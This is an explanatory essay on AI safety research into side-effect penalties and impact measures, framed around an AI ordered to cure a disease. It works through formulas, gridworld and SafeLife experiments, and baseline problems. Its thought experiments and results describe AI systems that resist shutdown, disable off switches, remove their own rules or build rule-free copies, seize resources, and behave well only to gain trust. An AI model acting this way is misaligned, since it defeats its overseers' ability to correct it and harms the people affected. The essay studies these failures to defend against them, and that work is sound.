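# Can an AI told to cure a disease be kept safe by side-effect penalties, impact measures and human approval?

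## The order to cure a disease and what could go wrong

AI safety researchers often illustrate a general problem with the example of a very capable AI ordered to cure a disease. Nearly everyone wants the cure, but the order doesn't mention patients' consent, the safety of bystanders or the many other things a human doctor would protect without being told. An AI that pursues the cure as hard as it can might therefore find a plan that works but hurts people along the way. Researchers have proposed several kinds of constraint to prevent this, including penalties for side effects and rules that a human must approve risky actions. Such a constraint has to keep people safe without also ruling out the cure, which is difficult because curing a disease is itself a large change to the world.

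### The thought experiments

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, described one version at a conference in Munich. He imagined someone asking a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The machine might induce tumours in the entire population so that it could run its trials in parallel, as Koch reported in *Germansplaining*, a newspaper column. NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*, a profile of Russell reprinted from The Times of London, describes the step before that, in which the system quickly reads all the literature and forms hypotheses that it then has to test. Human trials are slow partly because doctors must find volunteers who already have the disease and must look after them, and the machine's plan would avoid both delays.

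*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from a more modest order, "cure this person's cancer". A weak AI would probably carry it out as intended, by looking for compounds that attack cancer cells and spare other cells. A very powerful AI could also fulfil the order by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body, since this would destroy the cancer too.

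The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) shows how an order to cure cancer could fail even after it is refined. The AI has to choose between research that is very likely to cure half of all cancers and research that is moderately likely to cure 90% of them, so its designers must tell it to weigh how much cancer it removes, how fast, and with what probability of success. By these criteria, breaking into a nuclear base and launching all the missiles beats any medicine. It would end all cancer at once by killing everyone, and nuclear weapons are more certain to work than drugs.

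These stories show different problems. In some, the AI kills the patient, or everyone, which satisfies the wording of the order but defeats its purpose. A designer could fix the wording by counting only patients who end up alive and well. That fix would not protect the people in Russell's story, where the machine may really find the cure and the survivors may be healthy. Even a perfect definition of "cured" would not include the things this machine harms, such as people's right not to become experimental subjects. A better definition of the goal would help, but the AI also needs some further constraint to prevent these other harms.

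### What an incomplete objective does

Russell traces the trouble to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. The objective, or reward, is the quantity that designers set the system to make as large as possible, here some measure of the disease being cured. An optimiser is a system that searches for the plan scoring highest on that objective. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, the aim is a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, as Russell explains in *If We Succeed* (2022). In symbols, the system maximises

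E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes an early reward count for more than a late one. For a medical AI it is the mathematical form of "as quickly as possible".

Suppose the reward counts only cured patients. One plan recruits volunteers, cures 1,000,000 people and injures 100. Another experiments on people by force, cures 1,000,001 and injures ten million. The optimiser chooses the second plan because it cures one more person, and injuries don't affect the reward, however many there are. It will also tend to favour plans that take more people, laboratories and money, since all of these are useful for finding cures. Neither choice requires hostility towards people. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn,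 2016) describes a robot that has to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the family cat.

The injuries in the example are side effects in the technical sense, even though the machine causes them on purpose, because a side effect is any change the AI causes that is not part of its task. Russell uses "agent" for anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat, while people who build AI products now mostly use it for a system that takes a series of actions with tools rather than only answering questions. The narrower meaning is the relevant one for medicine, because a system that can order chemicals or enrol patients can do harm that a system that only answers questions cannot do directly.

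Alexander distinguishes open-ended goals, which call for doing something as much as possible, from closed-ended goals, which have a clear endpoint, and he locates most of the danger in the open-ended kind. An AI with one year to calculate as many digits of pi as it can has a reason to seize other computers and to resist being switched off, since it can't calculate anything while it is off. The same is true of an AI that must cure as many people as possible. A closed-ended goal such as "cure this person's cancer" weakens the incentive to grab resources, but the AI could still reach the endpoint by killing the patient, because the goal doesn't specify which methods are acceptable.

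### Why a list of prohibitions keeps growing

Adding the missing items to the AI's instructions guards only against harms that somebody has already thought of. In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), Russell imagines an AI that must reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds an efficient catalytic reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. If its designers forbid it to touch the oxygen, the reaction poisons the fish. Once they protect the fish, they have to think about the seaweed.

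An AI ordered to cure a disease also needs a list of things it must not do. Armstrong and Levinstein begin the list with "and don't kill anyone", then show that the designers must also rule out causing deaths inadvertently, imprisoning people, and reducing their happiness or free will. They argue that the list has to grow with the AI's power, because a system with more influence over the world can do damage in more ways.

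Alexander adds that an optimiser under a rule still ranks the forbidden plan highest and so has a reason to get round the rule. In his example, an AI is ordered to cure cancer without killing anybody. If it obeys, it has a 50% chance of a cure within five years. If it reprograms itself to remove the rule and then launches the missiles, it has a 100% chance today. If it is banned from reprogramming itself, it could still build a copy that lacks the rule. The rule's wording is also a problem, because an AI that releases a deadly virus could be said not to have killed anyone, since the virus did the killing. Changing the rule to "without causing any humans to die" would forbid too much. If a cure saves a million people, one of them will probably go on to commit a murder, and the cure will have caused that death.

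That last case is contrived, as Alexander admits, but a prohibition can still be too narrow to stop the harm or so wide that it also stops the cure. Nobody can check every clause for both faults in advance. This is the reason for a general constraint that limits what the AI does to the world without naming each thing worth protecting. Armstrong and Levinstein want an AI that would kill a few cancer cells and otherwise do nothing disruptive.

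Proposals for a general constraint fall into a few groups. One reduces the objective by a penalty that grows with the AI's side effects or overall impact on the world. Another keeps the AI close to a trusted policy, meaning an existing way of acting that people accept as reasonably safe, such as current clinical practice. A third requires a human to agree before the AI takes certain actions. Russell favours an approach related to human approval, in which the AI is uncertain what people want and so asks permission before it uses up the oxygen.

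### Whether an AI that understands the order is already safe

The main objection to all these stories is that no competent AI would misunderstand "cure cancer" so badly, and it has grown stronger with time. When Alexander wrote his FAQ in 2016, he could say that no AI would pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and agents, learn from vast amounts of human writing. A model asked for a way to cure cancer will describe drugs and trials, and it can explain why killing the patients does not count. On this view, the thought experiments describe a kind of machine that nobody is building.

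Alexander replies that understanding an intention differs from being driven by it. A superintelligent machine would know that people will hate its plan, but its command to cure cancer did not require their approval. He compares this with contraception. People understand that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but they use condoms anyway because they are motivated by the drive rather than by evolution's purpose.

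The analogy shows that one can exist without the other, but not that this has happened in any particular AI. The FAQ also assumes that computers follow instructions exactly as written, which fits language models poorly. A language model responds to "cure cancer" as its training has shaped it to, so the dispute becomes one about what the training has instilled. Russell is pessimistic about this. By Koch's account, he describes current systems as grown rather than designed, with training that amounts to saying "good dog" or "bad dog", and he says that the companies have no idea how the results work. If that is right, a model that behaves well may care about patients in some useful sense, or it may have learned what earns approval, and the two would look alike in ordinary use. Koch also relays a claim that AI systems "invariably" misbehave when testers give them a reason to, but this is a columnist's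 summary that names no models and gives no rates, so it is weak evidence. Real incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their scope are better evidence, and they belong with the discussion of how approval works today.

Designers might try to use the AI's understanding directly by ordering it to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants. Alexander worries that a sufficiently persuasive system could satisfy this order by changing what the programmer wants. Russell sees a mild form of this in social media, where companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks. According to mathematical models that he and his colleagues built, the algorithms learn to change users into people who click more readily. He concedes that the companies hold the data needed to check this.

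How well the case holds up depends on what sort of system people build. An explicit maximiser compares plans using a formula for its objective, so it will choose the extreme plan whenever that plan is available and scores highest, and every added rule is an obstacle for it to get round. An agent of 2026 is typically a language model that reads an instruction in ordinary words and acts through tools. It has no formula that counts cancer cases, and nobody can deduce from the order alone that it will use missiles. So the nuclear version of the story is a poor forecast of what it would do.

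Other parts of the argument do apply. The instruction still leaves out nearly everything, and the agent has to fill the gaps somehow in situations its training did not cover. The rewards developers use to train these systems also leave things out. And a laboratory may have an agent try to raise a number, such as the share of tumour cells that a compound kills in a dish. A compound that kills healthy cells too would score well on this measure. If the agent tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever raises the number, the whole system is an optimiser in the full sense, however well its model understands medicine.

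### Three tests for a constraint

The cure example makes it fairly easy to ask the same questions of every proposed constraint, including whether it prevents harm. The constraint has to stop the AI from killing the patient to remove her tumour, and it also has to protect people whom the definition of a cure doesn't cover, like the unwilling trial subjects. A constraint that blocks only the harms its designers listed is effectively a list of prohibitions.

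A safeguard must also leave the AI able to find a cure. An AI that does nothing harms nobody, but the disease goes on killing people. Alexander pictures a superintelligence sealed in a cave with no connection to the outside world and calls it "possibly safe but definitely useless". If the guards ask it for a cancer drug and then inject the drug into millions of people, the seal no longer protects anyone, because the drug could carry harm out of the cave. Armstrong and Levinstein want a low negative impact and a high positive one, but they limit impact in general because nobody can define all the negative impacts ahead of time.

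A constraint that works on a weak AI may work only because the AI is weak, and most experiments on impact penalties so far have used very simple agents in small simulated worlds. Russell told the Carnegie Council (2020) that fixed objectives caused little trouble for decades because the machines were mostly in laboratories and mostly stupid. A chess program has never tried to bribe the referee because it cannot conceive of doing so. According to Alexander, a medical AI of roughly human ability does research because it has no better options than human researchers have. Its good behaviour could mean that it is well built, but also that it would do something worse once it could, or that it is behaving well to gain trust.

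## What a side-effect penalty measures

A side-effect penalty lowers the AI's reward when its actions change the world, so that a plan with a small effect can beat one that achieves slightly more of the task. Most proposals share one formula:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world after the AI has acted. The baseline s′ is the state designers compare it with, usually some version of the world in which the AI did nothing. The deviation measure d measures how far s is from s′, and the penalty strength λ sets how much that distance counts against the task. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) treat the baseline, deviation measure and strength as separate design decisions, each with its own problems.

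The formula penalizes change because its designers hope change is easier to define than harm. Lindner and colleagues divide what a designer wants into a part about the task and a part about how the AI should treat its surroundings. A penalty on change is a rough substitute for the second part, which would otherwise need the ever-growing list of prohibitions. It assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. That assumption holds fairly well for a hospital but not for the disease, which nobody arranged and everyone wants to eliminate.

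A penalty is also more flexible than a ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that has to make an omelette with one that would break a vase by taking the shortest path across a room. Breaking eggs and breaking the vase are both irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but make the omelette impossible. A penalty of the right size outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette. In the same way, a penalty would let a surgical robot cut through skin to reach a tumour while discouraging it from knocking over a rack of samples on its way to the table.

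### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is if somebody switches it on, and how likely it is if the switch fails. If V stands for one combination of values, the deviation is the largest difference between the two probabilities:

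d = max over V of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|

This works even if nobody cares about Io, because the variables serve as tripwires. An AI that turned the world's hospitals and power stations into a cancer laboratory would disturb many of them. Each extra variable makes a loophole harder to find, since the AI has to keep all of them close to their expected values. A few variables, such as the AI's own electricity use, are unsuitable because they depend too directly on the switch. The whole county's electricity use would be suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

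The measure uses probabilities because small actions can have enormous consequences that nobody could foresee. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides the election. But before the vote, serving apricots made neither candidate more likely to win, so the penalty stays low.

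Taken literally, the formula would give even a catastrophe a tiny penalty. With billions of variables, any single combination of values is extremely unlikely whether the AI is on or off, so the two probabilities barely differ. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions, and a working measure would need some other way of adding up the differences. They also concede that an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

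They offer two main alternatives. One measures how important it is to know that the AI was on. It takes a large set of goals that people might have and asks how much this knowledge would change the expected success of any of them, given other facts S about the world:

d = max over goals u and facts S of |E(u | S, AI on) − E(u | S, AI off)|

The other alternative treats an effect as small if nobody could detect it later. If someone lived in 19th-century London and no trace of them remains, their impact was probably very low. For an AI, the measure is based on a hypothetical ideal reasoner who receives randomly chosen facts about the world some decades from now. The reasoner stops once the evidence favors one answer by ten to one on whether the AI was ever on. If that takes only a small share of the facts, the AI has had a large impact. A successful cure would be very easy to detect, so this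 measure needs an exception for it.

All of these versions need a task reward with an upper limit. Suppose λ is 10 and the AI earns 1 point for every patient it cures. A plan that scores the maximum of 1 on the first measure incurs a 10-point penalty, which is too small to deter the AI if the plan cures a million people. If the reward is instead capped at 1 point, earned when one particular patient recovers, a plan with a deviation of 0.05 loses half a point and is still worth carrying out. A plan with a deviation of 0.5 loses 5 points, so the AI does better by doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the AI should be able to get close to the ceiling easily. An AI near its ceiling has little to gain from further effort, so even a modest penalty can stop it from seizing another laboratory to raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%.

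Their proposal requires an AI that can predict the state of the whole world with and without itself, and they didn't test any of the measures in a program.

### Counting the states that remain reachable

Later researchers looked for measures simple enough to compute. One approach asks what the AI has made impossible. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

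where N is the number of steps the AI needs to get from x to y, and the discount factor γ is at most 1. If the AI can never get there, reachability is 0. If γ is exactly 1, the length of the journey doesn't matter and only permanent losses count. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

Unreachability, the simplest deviation measure of this kind, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

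d = 1 − reach(s, s′)

An AI that has moved a sample to another freezer, ten steps from where it belongs, would have a deviation of about 0.10. An AI that has destroyed the sample would have a deviation of 1, the maximum, because it can never restore the baseline. Once the task requires a single irreversible step, the AI has therefore incurred the full penalty, and no amount of further damage can increase it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

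Their remedy is relative reachability, which counts how many states the AI can no longer reach. For every possible state x, it compares the reachability of x from the baseline with its reachability from the actual state, and averages the losses:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states. The "max" means that the measure ignores any state that has become easier to reach.

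Suppose a laboratory holds three irreplaceable tissue samples. Each is either intact or destroyed, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. In the baseline, all three are intact and the AI can reach any of the eight states. If it destroys one sample, it can reach only the four states in which that sample is gone. With γ = 1, the deviations are as follows.

| Samples destroyed | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Unreachability |
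|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6/8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 | 1 |

Relative reachability gives the AI a reason to spare the second and third samples after it has used the first, but that reason gets weaker with each loss. Destroying the first sample adds 4/8 to the penalty, the second adds 2/8 and the third adds only 1/8. With a hundred samples, destroying the first would still add 1/2, and destroying the other 99 would together add slightly less than that.

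Exact relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the distance between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say this is not feasible for anything more complex than very small simulated worlds. They suggest using a set of representative states instead, with larger weights for states that people value more.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designers give the AI a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The AI never has to pursue them, but it keeps track of how well it could. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the AI could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares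 this with taking no action, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = task reward − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The penalty needs a scaling term because the units of a reward are arbitrary. If a designer multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by 100, the best way to pursue them would stay the same, but the unscaled penalty would be 100 times larger. Dividing by the AI's total ability when it does nothing cancels the factor of 100. This version of the scale requires all the auxiliary rewards to be positive.

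Suppose an AI has two auxiliary goals, sequencing tumour DNA and growing cell cultures, and each has a value of 10 if the AI does nothing. Burning down half the laboratory lowers both values to 5. The penalty is 5 + 5 = 10, which is divided by the scale of 20 and multiplied by λ, so the AI loses 0.5λ. If the AI instead takes over a neighbouring laboratory, both values rise to 15 and it loses the same 0.5λ.

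AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds if the AI becomes better at what people really want. Turner and colleagues justify this with the case of an AI that expects its operators to switch it off. An AI that is off can't achieve any of its goals, so hiding from the operators would greatly increase its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from hiding, but a penalty on gains gives it a reason to accept the shutdown. Penalising gains also discourages an AI from collecting laboratories and computers that it could use for almost anything. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can discourage desirable changes more than penalising losses does. A new cure would be a clear example, because it makes many new things possible.

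The auxiliary goals don't have to include the correct one. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who give an AI a faulty objective, notice the mistake and correct it. The correction helps only if the AI hasn't already destroyed something needed for the corrected objective. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean factory floor, and a broken machine with every goal that requires the machine. If many goals depend on the same things, an AI that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one too. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each possible state and no penalty for gains in ability.

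### Rewarding the AI for tasks it could do later

Relative reachability and AUP both started from an intuition about lost options. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive such a measure from the assumption that side effects matter because people may later want the AI to do something else in the same environment. If the AI breaks a vase, for example, it can't later put flowers in it.

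They therefore pay the AI a bonus for being able to do an unknown future task. Each possible state serves as the goal of one such task, and all of them are equally likely. If Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from state s to goal i, the bonus is

bonus(s) = λ · D(s) · (1/|S|) · Σᵢ E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where D(s) is 1 when the current task is finished and 1 − γ before that. An older method rewarded an AI only for being able to return to its starting state. That is the same formula with a single future task, and it fails once the current task requires something irreversible. Having broken an egg for the omelette, the AI would lose no more by setting the kitchen on fire.

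In its simple form, the bonus gives the AI a reason to stop other people from doing anything that would make future tasks harder, such as eating the food. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the AI with an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline. The AI earns the bonus for a task only once both of them could have completed it, so the number of steps becomes the larger of the two. In a world without chance, with n steps for the AI and n′ for the reference agent, the AI then loses

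γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0)

on each task. This is the same quantity that relative reachability averages. In the tissue-sample example, destroying one sample rules out four of the eight possible future tasks, which again gives 4/8. The two measures create the same incentives in such a world, but the newer one comes with a reason for caring about reachable states in the first place.

### Tests in gridworlds

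Most early experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Each board contains one tempting side effect, which the agent's reward leaves out but the experimenters include in a hidden score.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the deviation measures on a board where a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box sideways to a spot where the agent can still move it. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because an agent that moves the box back ends up on the other side of it. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible, agents with no penalty or with the unreachability penalty all scored 0. Agents with relative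 reachability or the AUP measure scored close to 1, averaged over 20 runs.

On another board, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. When relative reachability and AUP measured change against a baseline in which the agent never acts, the agent disabled the switch if only losses were penalised, but left it alone if gains were penalised too.

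Turner and colleagues used five boards. On three of them the agent could jam a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing human or disable an off switch, and the other two tested for bad incentives created by the choice of baseline. The hidden score gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for the side effect. The AUP agent had 30 random auxiliary goals, a penalty strength of 0.67 and a perfect model of its board, which it used to plan nine steps ahead. It achieved the best outcome on all five boards. An agent without a penalty passed the two baseline tests but jammed the crate, hit the human and disabled the switch. Relative reachability passed three boards. A version of AUP that penalised only losses passed every board except the one with the switch, which supports the argument for penalising gains as well.

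A simpler AUP agent without a model of its board also failed the test with the switch. It compared acting now with waiting one step. Because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, the two options looked almost the same. Turner and colleagues also varied the number of random goals and found that five were enough to prevent the side effect. They take this as evidence that the values of different goals are linked.

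The result with the pacing human is encouraging, because nobody had told the agent that people matter. But the random goals assigned a value to every state of a tiny board, including where the human stood, so removing the human was bound to affect many of those goals. The tuning also favored the penalty, since Krakovna and colleagues tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score for each board. Designers of a medical AI couldn't tune a penalty this way, because they would have no hidden score that includes the harms they forgot.

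Krakovna and colleagues used the same kind of board in their 2020 experiments. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state still caused side effects when the task required an irreversible action. An agent given the future-task bonus with a reference agent avoided these side effects.

### A larger test in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder set of environments and judged that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells come alive or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Patterns can grow or collapse chaotically, and an agent can disturb them just by walking past. The gridworlds in the earlier AUP tests had dozens of states, while SafeLife levels have billions.

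Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells, while nearby fragile green patterns did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Computing the values of dozens of random goals was impractical in environments this large, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They had the agent act randomly for 100,000 steps, trained a small neural network to compress its observations into one number, and used that number as the goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal before learning the real task with the penalty.

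The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The AUP figures are averages over several randomly generated sets of levels.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
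| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task and lowered the agent's reward on only one. Turner and colleagues had not expected a single, almost arbitrary auxiliary goal to work so well. They suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to reach, so one goal is about as good as another. They could not explain why four or eight goals did worse than one, when more goals had done better in the gridworlds.

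They also tested a much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start of the level. On the three tasks where little moved by itself, it did well on side effects, clearly beating AUP on two of them, though it earned less reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, because the level kept changing whatever it did. Patients arrive, recover and die all the time in a hospital, which makes it much more like that last task than the others, so AUP's result on that task is probably the most relevant of the four.

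The experiment has limits that matter for a medical AI. The experimenters tested the agents on their training levels. When they trained on more levels, side effects tended to rise, although AUP still did better than no penalty. An agent can also do serious damage while it is learning, since the penalty only shapes its final behaviour. At high penalty strengths, the agent stopped moving. Even the good results leave a quarter to three quarters of the damage in place, which would be unacceptable if the green cells were patients. Turner and colleagues warn developers not to rely blindly on a side-effect penalty, however well tested.

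All these results date from 2018 to 2020 and come from agents that learned from scratch in artificial worlds. An agent that reads papers, writes emails and orders reagents has no list of possible states, and nobody can compute exactly how well it could pursue some unrelated goal. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions, which could make the idea usable where exact values can't be computed.

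### The size of a change and the harm it does

All these measures share a weakness that better estimates would not remove. They record how much the AI changes, or how many options it removes, but people care about whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for its rate of production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The many possible reactions have different waste products, some harmless, such as oxygen, and others toxic. The AI will favour a reaction that releases little waste, even if most of that waste is poisonous.

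Changing the penalty strength, λ, doesn't help. Suppose one reaction releases two tonnes of oxygen and another releases one tonne of poison, for the same output. The penalty is 2λ for the first and λ for the second, so the AI prefers the second at every positive λ. A large enough λ makes it shut the plant down, but never makes it switch to the reaction that releases oxygen. The same penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost, because it applies to beneficial changes too.

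An AI that develops drugs could make the same mistake. Suppose its designers measure a drug's side effects by the share of 100 standard blood and urine readings that the drug alters. One drug cures the disease and shifts twelve readings slightly, with no effect on how the patients feel. Another cures it equally well but destroys the kidneys, which alters only the reading for kidney function. The first drug's deviation is 0.12 and the second's is 0.01, so the AI recommends the second.

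Relative reachability would do better in this case, since lost kidneys rule out many future states and the small shifts would soon pass. But permanence isn't the same as harm either. Killing a tumour is permanent, and that is the point of the treatment. An AI that ran a painful trial on people against their will, then restored them to full health, would leave nearly every state as reachable as before. The right to refuse consent protects people from such a trial even when it does no lasting damage, but a measure based on lost options would barely penalize it. AUP has a further gap because it measures the AI's abilities rather than the patients', so a death counts only to the extent that it changes how well the AI could pursue its auxiliary goals.

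In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel use a more extreme example to show that no neutral measure of an effect's size will work. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have shifted the Earth's balance very slightly, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. People would consider the killing far more significant because they care about human lives and hardly at all about where the planets will be in a billion years. An impact measure has to reflect such priorities to rank effects sensibly.

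Designers can try to fix this by building values into the measure. They can give each state in relative reachability its own weight, or choose auxiliary goals for AUP that reflect what people want, such as keeping patients' kidneys healthy. The AI would then avoid the second drug. But designers would also have to supply weights for hearing, fertility, privacy, consent and everything else a treatment might affect. Anything they forget has a weight of zero, so the AI can damage it without penalty, just as it could under the original order to cure the disease. Lindner and colleagues conclude that these value functions are themselves prone to misspecification. A designer who could state them completely could put them in the objective and would not need an impact measure.

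Naiff and Goel accept much of this but argue that impact is still easier to specify than value. The measure only has to be accurate for small impacts, since the AI should avoid large ones anyway, and it can safely overestimate impact. It can also use proxies. Nobody values the Moon's presence for its own sake in most decisions, but if it disappeared, many things people do value would change. People also agree more about what is important than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler would have disagreed about whether Germany should invade Poland, but both would have called the invasion a major event. Designers could therefore count an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so.

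This argument has some force for medicine. Doctors and patients disagree about which risks are worth taking, but hardly anyone would call kidney failure a minor effect, so a measure built from their combined judgement would flag the second drug. It would also flag the cure, because everyone agrees that ending a major disease is a momentous event. Overestimating impact is safe only in the sense that it stops the AI from acting, and inaction is harmful when patients are dying.

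Naiff and Goel suggest that a model could learn such judgements from human ratings after it has learned how the world works, perhaps in the form of a separate classifier that estimates an action's impact. This approach suits language models better than counting states does, since they already have a lot of knowledge about kidneys and consent. The ratings would still cover only the cases people thought to rate, and Naiff and Goel warn that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

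## What the AI's effects are compared with

The baseline in a side-effect penalty determines which changes count as the AI's own. Suppose a patient dies while an AI is working on a cure. If the baseline is the world as it was that morning, the AI is penalized for the death even if it had nothing to do with it. The AI isn't penalized for a death that would have happened anyway if the baseline is the world as it would have been without the AI. Researchers have mostly used three baselines, and each can give the AI a reason to do something nobody wants.

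### The world as it was at the start

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the AI began work. This is a good choice if only the AI changes things. If people change things too, the penalty also covers their changes, and the AI can avoid it by stopping them. Researchers call this behavior interference.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast without touching the sushi. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for differences from the starting state loses points when the person eats it. Agents with this kind of penalty, using either relative reachability or AUP, took the dish off the belt and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible, while an agent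 with no penalty scored 0.8.

In a cruder case from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a robot lost points whenever the features of a room differed from how they were at the start. One feature was the position of a toy train that ran round a track, so the robot immediately broke the train to keep it where it was.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave an exact test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty or bonus for side effects. If any plan then scores higher than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the AI has a reason to interfere. In their smallest example, the world starts in state A and moves permanently to state B unless the AI prevents this. The AI can reach both states from A but only B from B. If it earns a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, it will keep the world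 in A unless a task that needs A is very unlikely. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that means at most a hundredth as likely as a task that needs B.

Recovery from measles is a change of this kind, because it usually leaves the patient immune for life. An AI with such a bonus would do better to keep the patient ill, since it could still let him recover later, but once he recovered it could never give him measles again.

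### The world had the AI done nothing

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the AI isn't penalized for letting it happen. With this baseline, the agent scored close to the best possible on the sushi board under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried. With their later future-task bonus, the agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with one. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

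A different problem appears when the task is to prevent something. On another board, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so from then on the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. This is offsetting, which means undoing the consequences of the completed task to return to the baseline. Agents with the discounted form of relative reachability did this and scored 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98.

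In *AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk on why alignment is hard, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a penalty that adds up how far everything in the world ends up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. One of the faults he lists is "If cancer cured, make sure the patient still dies." On a larger scale, an AI that cured cancer across a country could kill enough people to bring the death rate back to its old level.

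Like the vase, the patient will be lost unless the AI acts, and the baseline includes that loss. The starting-state baseline doesn't have this fault, because the vase is intact and the patient is alive at the start. All the penalties did well on the vase board with the starting-state baseline.

Some deviation measures also avoid offsetting. Relative reachability did so when it counted only permanent losses, because an agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back and so has lost nothing. Saving a patient likewise counts as no loss, since she can still die later. But this version of the measure also ignores temporary harm.

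Chance makes the inaction baseline harder to define. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The AI shouldn't interfere in that one case, and it shouldn't break the vase in the other nine, so it has to know which case it is in. A programmer can replay the same random events with and without the AI in a simulation, but nobody knows how to do this in the real world.

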